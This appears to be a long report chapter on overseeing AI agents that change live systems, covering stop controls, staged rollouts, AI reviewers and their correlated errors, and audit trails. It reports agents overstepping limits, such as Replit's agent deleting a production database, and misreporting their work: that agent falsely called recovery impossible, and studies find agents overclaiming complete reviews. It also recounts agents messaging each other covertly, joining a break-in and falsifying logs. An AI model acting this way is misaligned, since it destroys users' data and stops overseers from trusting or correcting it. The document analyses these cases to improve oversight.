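A stop can work very quickly if its designers chose it in advance. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, in what became known as the flash crash. A joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, says that a large investor had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion.

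The program had a kind of rate limit, in that it aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. As prices fell, fast automated traders began passing the same contracts back and forth, which increased the volume, so the program sold faster. An agent that may change "5% of active servers an hour" could have the same problem if its own changes increase the number of active servers, so a fixed maximum is safer.

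At 2:45:28 PM, an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the futures contract for five seconds. During the pause, the pressure to sell eased and buyers returned. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and soon began to rise. The pause did little harm, and its timing is persuasive evidence that it helped stop the fall, though one event can't prove that prices would have kept falling without it.

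The pause covered only that contract. Many individual shares kept falling on other exchanges, and some traded for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades because the prices were absurd. A circuit breaker on one system therefore gives only limited protection to other systems that react to that system. The stop control for an AI agent that manages many systems has to cover everything the agent is changing.

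### Stopping halfway

Halting the futures market was easy because each trade was complete in itself. In many coordinated changes, the steps depend on each other. Suppose the shop's agent is replacing customer numbers with longer ones, and somebody presses the stop button after it has updated the database and the login system but not the payment system. Customers can log in but can't pay, because the payment system still expects the old numbers. Finishing or reversing the change would be better than stopping there.

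Stopping an agent partway through updating ten systems in a fixed order can leave nine different combinations of updated and outdated systems. The number rises to 1,022 if the agent can update them in any order. Few companies test even the nine combinations possible with a fixed order. Knight Capital's servers were already partly updated before trading began, with seven updated and one not.

Engineers can avoid the problem by planning the change so that the shop works after every step. The agent first makes the database accept both kinds of number. It then moves the other systems to the new kind one by one, and removes the old numbers only when nothing uses them. A person can stop the agent at any point before the removal without breaking the shop. This approach takes longer because the agent has to wait between steps and maintain both kinds of number. If a change can't be divided this way,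 it makes sense to have a person review it beforehand, since stopping it halfway may do as much harm as letting it finish.

Actions that affect other organisations are harder to interrupt without causing problems. Eurasia Review gives the hypothetical example of a hospital's purchasing agent that orders supplies just before its connection fails. The supplier accepts the order, but the confirmation never arrives. If the agent tries again when the connection returns, the hospital gets two shipments. If the hospital keeps the agent switched off, it may delay supplies that patients urgently need.

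If each order has a unique number, the supplier can ignore repeats. Staff must also check whether the original approval is still valid after the interruption. In a case that involved no AI agent, the city council of Hamilton, New Zealand, took similar care after the Microsoft outage by keeping its online services closed over a weekend and reopening them one at a time after checks.

The stop control also has to work during a failure. If the agent, its stop button and the backup system all use the same login service, one fault can disable all three. When the Meta director's agent kept running despite stop commands from her phone, she had to get to her computer to end the program. A company should test in advance that it can withdraw an agent's permissions by a separate route.

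### What waiting costs

Rolling out a change in small steps takes time, and some changes are urgent. Reuters' *Microsoft declares 'Code Red' after historic outage, internal memos show* (2026) reports that one urgent Microsoft fix, in a separate incident, took five to six days to reach every customer. The company wants fixes for its most urgent security problems to be safely installed worldwide within an hour of detection. At Microsoft's scale, a staged rollout can receive enough requests in that hour to reveal a crash, but it would not reveal a fault that appears weekly or a defect like the one from July.

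The pressure to install fixes quickly has grown because AI models now find many security flaws, and attackers may soon find the same ones. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in fixing flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that companies don't always have time to test every update fully. Tech Jack Solutions reports that a US government directive of June 2026 gives civilian agencies three days to fix the most dangerous flaws.

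In November 2026, several officials blamed this rush for outages at banks and government agencies. Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said on 17 November that organisations were under pressure to install many fixes at once on systems not built for it. A spokesperson for Warner told Forlini that botched fixes were linked to outages at banks and the National Security Agency (NSA). The Washington Sun, citing three people familiar with the discussions, reported that bank chiefs and the NSA had privately told Congress much the same.

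The public evidence is weaker than these statements suggest. Warner called his assessment preliminary, and IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* points out that his statement gave no technical findings and established no common cause. According to Singh's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities*, Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said only that she suspected multiple fixes had caused the NSA outage. The NSA cited scheduled routine maintenance. *Банковские руководители и АНБ представили в Конгрессе объяснение массовых сбоев* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase blamed software errors. These explanations don't rule out a hurried fix, since an organisation can install one during routine maintenance, and a bad fix would be a software error.

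The rush is a poor explanation for two of the largest failures, however. Warner himself said the FAA ground stop had nothing to do with security fixes, according to WTVR's *Warner on recent tech outages*. Microsoft's faulty change dated from July and took weeks to install, so nobody had rushed it out that week. The company's detailed timeline is also consistent with its denial that an AI agent was to blame.

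It is also unclear whether there was an unusual wave of outages. Rob Karas of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency compared the week with the previous 52 weeks and found that outages were "up a little bit", according to MeriTalk (2026). His comparison doesn't show that the rush is harmless, because a few outages can become much larger while the total number barely changes. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, spoke of companies fixing flaws "on much larger scale". But when a congressman asked him whether five outages in one week were a coincidence, Clayton said his gut told him they were.

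None of these accounts shows that an AI agent made the changes. AI found many of the flaws, but as far as anyone has shown, people decided what to install and when. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that the person who approves a fix sees a recommendation but not the systems the fix affects. If he is right, the review that some of these fixes received beforehand was of little use.

To see how long an urgent fix should wait, suppose a bank learns of a flaw that attackers have a 0.1% chance of exploiting on any given day. An attack would cost $100 million, so each day of delay costs $100,000 on average. One fix in 100 is faulty and would cause a $20 million outage. Trying the fix on a few computers first would reveal 40% of faulty fixes in the first hour and another 10% in the next 23 hours.

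| Waiting period | Expected outage cost it avoids | Expected cost of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | $80,000 | $4,200 |
| Next 23 hours | $20,000 | $95,800 |

Waiting for the first hour is worthwhile, and would be even if the risk of attack were 19 times higher, but waiting for the rest of the day is not. Urgency is therefore a good reason to shorten the waiting periods but rarely a good reason to skip the canary. With a canary, CrowdStrike's update would almost certainly have failed within that first hour, on a small number of computers.

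## AI systems that review other AI systems' changes

In machine review, a second AI system checks each change before it takes effect and passes only the doubtful ones to a person. A staged rollout, by contrast, reveals a fault only after the change has reached at least one live system.

Emre Kazim, whose company Holistic AI sells software for governing AI, argues for using AI to review AI in SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall. It's time for AI to oversee AI* (2026). He says nobody can follow systems that make millions of decisions a second, so human review can at best explain a failure afterwards. In his view, people should set the rules and answer for the results, while a separate AI system checks individual actions. A machine reviewer can also check every change, however long or repetitive the work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) adds that human approval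 becomes the bottleneck once agents work for hours or many work in parallel.

The best evidence for this view comes from auto mode, the automated check that Anthropic added to Claude Code in March 2026. By 12 November, it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In the experiment where paid testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic found no decline in long sessions.

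Adding the testers to auto mode would hardly have helped. Auto mode let 116 of the 1,053 commands through, and the testers refused only six of those. At their overall refusal rate of 13.6%, they would have refused about 16. The commands that got past the software seem to have been harder for people to spot too. However, all the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a harmful change to a live system often looks routine.

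### What makes a reviewer independent

A second reviewer is most useful if its mistakes differ from those of the agent and any other reviewer. Whether they do depends on its model, information, incentives and instructions.

A model can review its own changes better than one might expect if it does so in a new conversation, although using a different model is the more obvious step. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested models as monitors on four sets of coding and tool-use tasks. The models missed risky or incorrect actions more often when the actions appeared as their own earlier turns in the conversation than when they appeared in a new conversation. Telling a model that an action came from the same model did not by itself cause this leniency.

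A reviewer can also be more independent if it sees less. Auto mode's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. The reviewer did worse on Anthropic's test of overeager actions when it also saw the explanations and the results of earlier actions.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shall We Approve?* that the same command for rebuilding a project may delete only temporary files in one folder but source code in another. Their reviewer, Caper, runs each command in an isolated environment, reads a short report of the effects, and either keeps the result or restores the earlier state.

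Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 dangerous tasks, each paired with a safe task that had the same request and the same command. Showing the reviewer a report of the command's effects greatly reduced its errors. The share of safe tasks it blocked fell from 61.8% to 1.0%, and the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 17.6% to 7.8%. On a separate set of 682 tasks, harm occurred in 19.7% without any review, 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper. The comparison with Anthropic's product is imperfect because Wu and colleagues designed Caper and ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its reviewer.

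A trial run can't show every effect of a change. Caper's environment has no network connection, because nobody can roll back a message once it has left the environment. A trial run, like a canary release, also tests a change only under the conditions at the time.

A developer's choice of what to reward can bias an AI reviewer, even though the reviewer has no career to protect. A reviewer tuned mainly to avoid interruptions will lean towards approval, and a company that sells both the agent and the reviewer has a commercial reason to tune it that way. Even a reviewer from another company can miss a bad change if it shares the agent's instructions or information. If the shop told both systems to cut the cloud bill, both might count a slower alarm as a saving. If both relied on the same outdated note about the database's capacity, that one error would mislead both, which is a common cause failure.

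### When two reviewers make the same mistakes

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of harmful changes. If their errors are independent, both miss 10% × 10% = 1% of harmful changes. If the second reviewer instead misses 60% of what the first misses, 10% × 60% = 6% get through. The second reviewer then catches only 40% of the harmful changes the first missed, rather than 90%.

Researchers usually report such dependence as a correlation *ρ*, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 if both reviewers always err on the same cases. If each misses a share *p*, the share that both miss is

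*p*² + *ρ* × *p*(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 10%, the 6% case corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured the same correlation among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, three leading models from different companies. The models judged which of two answers was better in 400 cases. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

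The finding fits earlier work in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions, 71 models on another 14,042, and 20 models that rated how well CVs matched jobs. Among the 71 models, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. The 60% in the example above is a different measure, the chance that the second reviewer errs at all when the first does. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

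Adding more reviewers helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. With *k* judges and an average correlation *ρ*, the panel carries about as much information as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable disagreements, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer.

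The evidence is mixed on whether buying the reviewing model from another company helps. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, found a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation between leading models from the same provider (0.40) as between those from different providers (0.42). Pairing a leading model with a small open one reduced the correlation to 0.07, but the small models were wrong about a third of the time.

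A weak reviewer can still be useful as a second reviewer if it tends to miss different faulty changes from the first. If a strong reviewer misses 8% of faulty changes and a weak one misses 34%, with a correlation of 0.07 between their misses, about 3.6% get past both. With two strong reviewers that each miss 8% and a correlation of 0.56, about 4.8% would get past both. But the weak reviewer would probably raise far more false alarms.

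The accuracy of a review also depends on how the company combines the reviewers' verdicts. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%. A company reviewing changes can hold a change if any reviewer objects, instead of requiring a majority, but it will then also hold every change that any reviewer flags by mistake.

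These studies mostly tested judgements about text, so the correlation for changes to live systems could be higher or lower. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) proposes a more direct test, planting known defects in realistic code changes and comparing reviewers from the same model and from different models. Until someone measures the correlation for live changes, a company shouldn't rely on a figure it gets by multiplying two miss rates.

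### Error rates of a reviewer in use

Auto mode skips review for actions it treats as low-risk, such as reading files. A fast filter checks all other actions and sends those it flags to a slower stage that reasons about each one.

Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions, and on 52 real cases in which the agent had tried something dangerous that the user had not authorised. The reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions and let through 17% of the dangerous ones (about nine of the 52). With so few dangerous cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as authorised by the user.

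Vague requests make it harder to judge what the user has consented to. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cancelling old jobs when some belonged to other people. Of the 253 actions that changed something, auto mode allowed 81% of the unsafe ones and blocked 19.8% of the safe ones. So many unsafe actions were allowed partly because over a third of all the actions never reached the reviewer, but the reviewer also allowed 70.3% of the unsafe actions that did reach it.

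Ji and colleagues say that their result doesn't contradict the 17%, because they deliberately chose hard cases. They also tested an early version of the reviewer, which Anthropic has since strengthened. But the gap between 17% and 81% is a warning to anyone planning to use such a reviewer for an AI manager, because "Cut the cloud bill" is closer to the ambiguous requests than to a typical coding task. The company would need to measure the miss rate on its own changes.

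### How many alarms are real

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms when harmful changes are rare. The table applies Anthropic's published rates to 100,000 changes.

| Reviewer and share of changes that are harmful | Harmful changes caught | Harmful changes missed | False alarms | False alarms per real one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages, 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 17 | 400 | 4.8 |
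| Fast filter alone, 1 in 1,000 | 93 | 7 | 8,492 | 91 |
| Both stages, 1 in 10,000 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 400 | 48 |

In the first row, a person would see about 483 alarms, roughly one in six of them real. Checking six an hour would take about 80 hours, compared with nearly 17,000 hours to review every change. The person would also find a real problem about once an hour, which gives them a reason to stay alert. In the other two rows, at least 98% of the alarms are false, which would probably recreate approval fatigue. A company whose agents rarely do harm therefore needs an AI reviewer that raises fewer false alarms, even though there are fewer harmful changes to catch.

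Tired human reviewers could also approve harmful changes that the AI reviewer flagged. If a person had the final say on all 83 real alarms and refused only 13.6% of them, the same rate as Anthropic's testers, the company would stop 11 harmful changes instead of 83. A person who sees a warning should do better, but the safer default is to keep a change blocked unless somebody gives a specific reason to allow it. Auto mode mostly avoids the problem by returning the block to the agent, which usually finds a safer way to continue. It switches to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

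Some of an AI reviewer's false alarms are worth reading. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Claude 5.5 models rejected correct code fixes 27 times, but in 18 of those cases they identified a real defect that the official fix also contained. The models supported nearly all their rejections with a concrete demonstration of the fault, which a person can check faster than a warning without one.

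Machine review looks valuable under the invented figures used earlier, in which one change in 10,000 is harmful and causes a $5 million loss. A machine reviewer that misses 17% of harmful changes leaves an expected loss of $85 per change, compared with $475 for a tired human reviewer. Adding a second machine reviewer with the same miss rate would reduce that to about $14 if the two reviewers' errors were independent, but only to $54 if their errors had a correlation of 0.56.

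### Who reviews the reviewer?

If an AI agent needs a reviewer because people can't fully trust it, an AI reviewer seems to need one too, and so on without end. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, a report on a workshop of 30 experts, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) ask "who watches the watcher" when a security agent monitors a home. They also expect that overseeing many interacting agents may need help from AI, which would lengthen the chain of reviewers.

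Kazim responds that the reviewer is separate from the agent, works under rules that people set, and keeps a log of reversible actions. Separation prevents the agent from approving its own work, but it doesn't show that the reviewer reviews changes well. Some actions also can't be reversed.

People can find out how good the reviewer is without checking all its decisions, by planting harmful test changes where they can't take effect. If the reviewer catches 300 out of 300, the company can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of changes of that kind, though the test is little help for other kinds. Reading a random sample of approved changes is much less efficient. In the first row of the table, only about one approved change in 5,900 is harmful, so a sample of 1,000 would contain no harmful changes about 84% of the time.

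A better reply to the regress is to end the chain with a narrow checker that applies fixed rules. The online shop could have used this one:

peak queries per second × (1 + permitted retries) ≤ queries the database can handle per second.

The rule would have allowed the smaller database, since 240 × 2 = 480 is below 500. Two minutes later, it would have refused the higher retry limit, since 240 × 4 = 960 is above 500. Engineers can test such a rule with values just below, at and just above the limit, and with missing values. The same inputs will give the same answer every time. Engineers can't test a general model this thoroughly, because it accepts any request in any wording.

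Narrow checkers can still be wrong, as CrowdStrike's was when it passed the faulty update. The shop's rule would also fail if somebody entered the wrong capacity, and somebody could write it only after realising that retries could overload the database. A general AI reviewer may be more useful for finding such combinations, which engineers can then turn into rules.

Fixed rules work well when a program can look up the facts that determine whether a change is acceptable, such as which system the agent is changing, how many records it will delete, how much money it will spend, where data will go, or whether a recent backup exists. They are poorly suited to judging whether a new tax rate is correct, whether a table is really obsolete, or what a user meant by "clean up".

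Many security instructions are hard to express as permission rules. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared security instructions that developers had written for Claude Code with the product's built-in permission rules. The rules could enforce an estimated 16.6% of the instructions, and human checks suggested that this estimate was too high. The rules can match a command, a file location or a web domain, but they can't inspect content, which an instruction such as "never commit secrets" requires. A program that scans files for passwords could enforce part of that instruction, so the 16.6% figure applies only to the built-in rules, not to fixed rules in general.

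Anthropic also designed the general reviewer in auto mode never to approve certain actions, such as sending private code or passwords to an outside service, even if the user seems to have agreed. The reviewer still has to recognise these actions, but for them it no longer has to judge whether the user consented, which was its main source of error.

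## Finding out afterwards what was changed and why

Human and AI reviewers both miss some harmful changes. When one does damage, the company has to work out what happened so it can repair the damage and prevent a repeat. It relies on an audit trail, a record of who or what changed which system, when, on whose authority and for what stated reason.

An audit should answer six questions. The table shows how well a complete log would answer them for the online shop's outage.

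| Question | Answer in the shop's log |
|---|---|
| What changed? | The database's size, the retry limit and the alarm threshold |
| In what order? | 14:00, 14:02 and 14:03 |
| Which agent made the changes? | The one with the job of cutting the cloud bill |
| On whose authority? | The person who set that goal, who never saw the three changes |
| For what reason? | Only what the agent wrote at the time |
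| Which changes caused the harm? | No answer |

A log lists what happened, but finding the cause of a failure also requires working out what would have happened without each change. The shop's outage required both the smaller database and the extra retries, while the slower alarm only delayed the engineer's response. The log doesn't show this difference, and all three entries look equally harmless.

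### Searching 20 changes for the cause

Suppose the agent had made 17 other changes that afternoon, 20 in all. If no change does harm by itself, the engineers would have to consider 190 pairs (20 × 19 / 2) and 1,140 groups of three (20 × 19 × 18 / 6) as possible joint causes. Testing them all at ten minutes each would take about 222 hours.

The engineers can do much better if they have a test copy of the shop in which all 20 changes together reproduce the outage. They start again with the original settings and apply only the first ten changes. If the outage still occurs, those ten contain a harmful combination; otherwise, the combination needs at least one later change. They keep halving the range and need at most five tests to find the change at which the outage first appears. They then keep that change applied and search the earlier ones for the change it combines with, which takes up to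 five more tests. A final test confirms that the two changes are enough to cause the outage.

| Changes | Pairs | Groups of three | Most tests needed to find a harmful pair by halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 11 |
| 200 | 19,900 | 1,313,400 | 17 |
| 10,000 | About 50 million | About 167 billion | 29 |

Finding the fault therefore takes less work than the number of possible combinations suggests. But halving assumes that later changes don't hide the fault, and that engineers can leave out one change without breaking later ones. Engineers also have to keep searching after they find one cause. The first five tests would identify the higher retry limit, but an engineer who stopped there would miss the undersized database.

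Reproducing the outage is usually harder than finding which changes caused it. A test copy with ordinary traffic and no network fault would run normally even with all 20 changes in place, so the engineers would have no failure to trace.

### Gaps between the logs

The engineers also have to assemble the list of changes, which may come from several systems with separate clocks. If the monitoring system's clock runs 90 seconds slow, its log will show the 14:03 alarm change at 14:01:30, before the retry change at 14:02. That mistake would be harmless here, but the order was decisive in the AWS outage of October 2025, because an old plan overwrote a newer one. When agents act faster, a smaller clock error can reverse the recorded order of two changes.

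Jenkins and colleagues point out that an agent may combine a model, tools and data from different organisations, so the company investigating a failure may not control all the logs it needs. They add that when one instruction sets off a long chain of actions, each step makes it harder to say who was responsible.

If several agents share a credential, the log identifies the account but not the agent. Sometimes nobody records the agent at all. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 real programming sessions, labels some agents "unknown" because early versions of a recording tool didn't save that information.

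Even a complete log may be too long to read. If an AI agent makes 10,000 changes and an engineer spends one minute on each entry, reading the log takes about 167 hours. The engineer could ask the agent for a summary instead, but would then be relying on the agent's account of its own work.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted Jason Lemkin's production database during a freeze. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, then relied on an account of what the agent had changed and why.

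When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run commands without permission, panicked when its queries came back empty, and destroyed months of work. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his post saying that the agent had called a rollback "impossible in this case" and claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin then found that the rollback worked. According to The Stack, Replit's quick-start guide said that a rollback also reverses database changes.

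Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the agent's report that it had deleted production data. But the agent's claim that the data could not be recovered was false. That claim could have done the most damage, because a user who believed it might not have tried to recover the data. It was also easy to believe because it came with an apology and an admission of serious fault. Lemkin told Fortune afterwards that he should have challenged what the agent told him.

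Nobody can check the agent's claim that it panicked. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives two reasons to discount such statements. Developers train models on human writing, which is full of descriptions of feelings, so a model can produce them whatever is happening inside it. A model also plays a character, and could just as well play a calm one. A person might write "I panicked" after deleting a database, and that is enough to explain why the agent wrote it.

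Panic would also be a useless audit finding, because a company couldn't use it to decide what to fix. Masad's more practical explanation was that an agent working on the development version could delete data from the production database. Replit responded by separating the two databases automatically.

### What agents leave out of their reports

The Replit agent was answering questions after an obvious disaster, but recent research shows that agents' routine reports are also unreliable. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on file-review tasks, such as checking a payment service before release. All the files were short enough for the models to read. The study compared each agent's final report with the record of files it had opened, counting a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line unique to that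 file.

In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent did not open every file. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent wrote a misleading report, either claiming a complete review or not mentioning the unopened files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened everything. An AI model classified the reports, so some of the labels may be wrong, but the researchers checked the records directly to see which files the agents had opened.

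The study covered reviews of files, and agents may report changes to live systems more accurately. But the result is still worrying for a company that uses AI reviewers. If a reviewer says it checked every setting a change affects, the company should confirm this in the reviewer's record of what it read.

Agents' reports on real programming work also leave out a great deal. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared agents' closing reports with the logs of 5,851 sessions. A report mentioned about one action in 11, and a reader with only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log.

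Leaving things out of a report isn't necessarily dishonest, since a useful summary doesn't list every file an agent opened. But the researchers found that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done. Reports may therefore be least accurate when something unexpected has happened, which is when an auditor needs them most. The researchers also tried to measure how many of the agents' claims were false, but drew no conclusion because their automatic check disagreed too often with human judgement.

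Users catch some false reports. Smyth and colleagues note that inaccurate reports made up 22.58% of the failures identified in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, a study of 20,574 sessions. But the study counted a failure only if the developer objected, so it missed every false report that the developer believed.

### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

An explanation that an agent writes after acting can't have influenced the action. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and this text, called a chain of thought, could have influenced the action. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it correctly describes the part of the model's computation that produced the output. A plausible list of steps can be unfaithful if something else determined the output.

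Researchers often test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems in writing, mention the hint less than 20% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes models that wrote that they saw no hint when they had demonstrably used it.

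These results may be too pessimistic for an AI manager. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning models are substantially more faithful than other models, and that faithfulness varies with the task. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), a review of the research, reports that written steps influence the answer more when a problem requires more computation. An agent that traces a fault through several systems may depend on its notes much more than a model answering a single question does.

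The review also cites the conclusion that reading a model's reasoning can reveal bad behaviour but can't rule it out. If the shop's agent wrote that a slower alarm would save money on logging, the engineers would have a good lead, but they would learn little if it wrote nothing suspicious.

Asking a model how it usually behaves can't reliably replace watching what it does. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models multiple-choice questions about their typical behaviour, and the answers only partly matched what the models did in everyday tasks.

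### The records of the Hugging Face incident

According to OpenAI's technical report on its agents' break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, the activity began on 8 July 2026 and the break-in took place on 11–13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, 11 days after the activity began. It connected this to Hugging Face the next day, four days after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion.

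The delay occurred even though OpenAI had records. One of its teams had seen agents exchanging unapproved messages in May, and monitoring systems raised alarms in late June and early July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the communication between agents mattered. Many of the agents had also been using the same credential, which OpenAI removed from new work in early July.

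Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI trying to reconstruct the events. METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

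The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens, so 1,300 transcripts of that length would take more than 30 working years. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. One agent missed a lot of data when preparing a draft chart. Another wrote a misleading summary because it left out that an action was plainly malicious and deceptive. The agents ran on one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR says it can't rule out that the agents lied.

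Agents had also falsified entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts, at least 96. All the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests. They saw no sign of falsification on a larger scale, but could have missed subtler cases. Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and none recorded the time of each action, so the investigators had to estimate the order of events.

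Even so, they pieced together the main sequence of events. They estimate that their data covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board, and the agents often wrote openly about what they were trying to do. The falsified entries come from a hacking test, so they are weak evidence about ordinary business agents, but they show that an investigator can't assume an agent's log is accurate.

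It is harder still to explain why the agents were inclined to behave this way, and the investigation did not cover how their training produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation, including trying to trace such behaviour to particular training runs, could take weeks or months.

### Records that an investigator can use

The easiest way for a company to improve its records before anything goes wrong is to give each agent its own identity, so that the log shows which agent made each change. Each entry should also include the model version and the instructions in force, since either may change later.

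The company should also keep its logs where agents cannot edit or delete them. Software can add a code to each entry, calculated from its contents and the entry before it, so that a later edit leaves a mismatch. This protects an entry only after it reaches the log. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents altered the system that carried out their commands so that it ran a different command from the one in the transcript. Those entries were false from the start. The system that the agent changed is a better source. If the shop's database records every command it receives, an engineer can compare that record with the agent's log and investigate any differences.

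Each change should also carry the number of the request that led to it. An engineer at the shop could then search three separate logs for the number of the "cut the cloud bill" request and find all three changes within minutes. The search would also show that a person had approved the goal but none of the changes. It wouldn't show which changes caused the outage, but the engineer would have far fewer to test.

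Detailed records can compromise privacy. Jenkins and colleagues note that the audit trail of a medical agent may contain intimate information about patients. They suggest dividing the trail into layers with different access rights, and setting different retention periods for routine data and evidence a regulator may need. The shop could let most of its engineers see which setting changed and when, and reserve the agent's full transcript for investigating incidents.

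### Replaying the changes and rerunning the agent

With good records, engineers can replay the changes in a test copy by applying the same commands in the same order. The agent takes no part, so its behaviour can't affect the result. The halving search relies on this kind of replay to find which changes caused the harm.

Rerunning the agent means giving it the original goal again to learn why it made a choice or whether it would do so again. This is much less reliable, because a model's output is usually partly random. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich note that output can vary even at the setting meant to remove the randomness. A different command early on can produce a different result, after which the agent may act differently.

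A few harmless reruns are poor evidence that the agent didn't make the change, or that it is safe to use again. If an agent makes a certain harmful choice in 5% of runs, there is about a 36% chance (0.95^20) that the choice won't appear in 20 reruns. Engineers would need 59 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Reruns are more useful for comparing instructions. The shop could run its agent 100 times with the goal "cut the cloud bill" and 100 times with the same goal plus an instruction to keep all alarms unchanged. If the agent slowed an alarm in 40 of the first 100 runs but only 2 of the second 100, the engineers would have evidence that the instruction affects its decisions, without asking it to explain itself.

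Sometimes investigators can't rerun the agent that made a change. The METR investigators couldn't question the main model behind the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had deactivated it. If an agent has changed its own instructions since the event, rerunning it also doesn't test the agent as it was when it made the decision.

### Are human teams easier to audit?

The fourth premise in the argument for prior review is that the record may not show what happened. Human organisations have this problem too, because employees forget things, share passwords and protect themselves. Amazon and its staff still disagree about what to blame for the Kiro outage. People also tidy up their accounts. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite Lucy Suchman's argument, now about four decades old, that the appearance of having followed a plan is largely reconstructed afterwards.

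In some respects, agents are easier to audit than people. Software can record every command an agent gives, while much of what people do in an office is never recorded. The METR investigators could read the working notes of more than a thousand participants, which nobody investigating a human conspiracy could expect. A company can also rerun an agent's decision hundreds of times, which it can't do with an employee's.

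Questioning an agent about past changes is less useful than questioning a person. If three engineers had made the shop's changes, one of them might remember a colleague's warning that nobody had written down. An agent questioned a month later usually has only the saved record, so its explanation adds little to what an auditor could read there. The company also can't deter it from lying by threatening to dismiss it.

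A log can also become too long for people to read, and more staff may not solve this. Auditors then need AI to read it for them, and they have to decide how far to trust that AI's account as well.

The premise is therefore weakest for what changed, when, and which agent did it, because a company that prepares in advance can record all of that reliably. It is much stronger for causes and reasons. At 19:45, the shop's engineer could have a complete log of the agent's three changes, restart the overloaded database, and restore service within minutes. But if nobody worked out that the smaller database and the extra retries were dangerous together, the next network fault at a busy hour would take the shop down again.

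## Undoing coordinated changes

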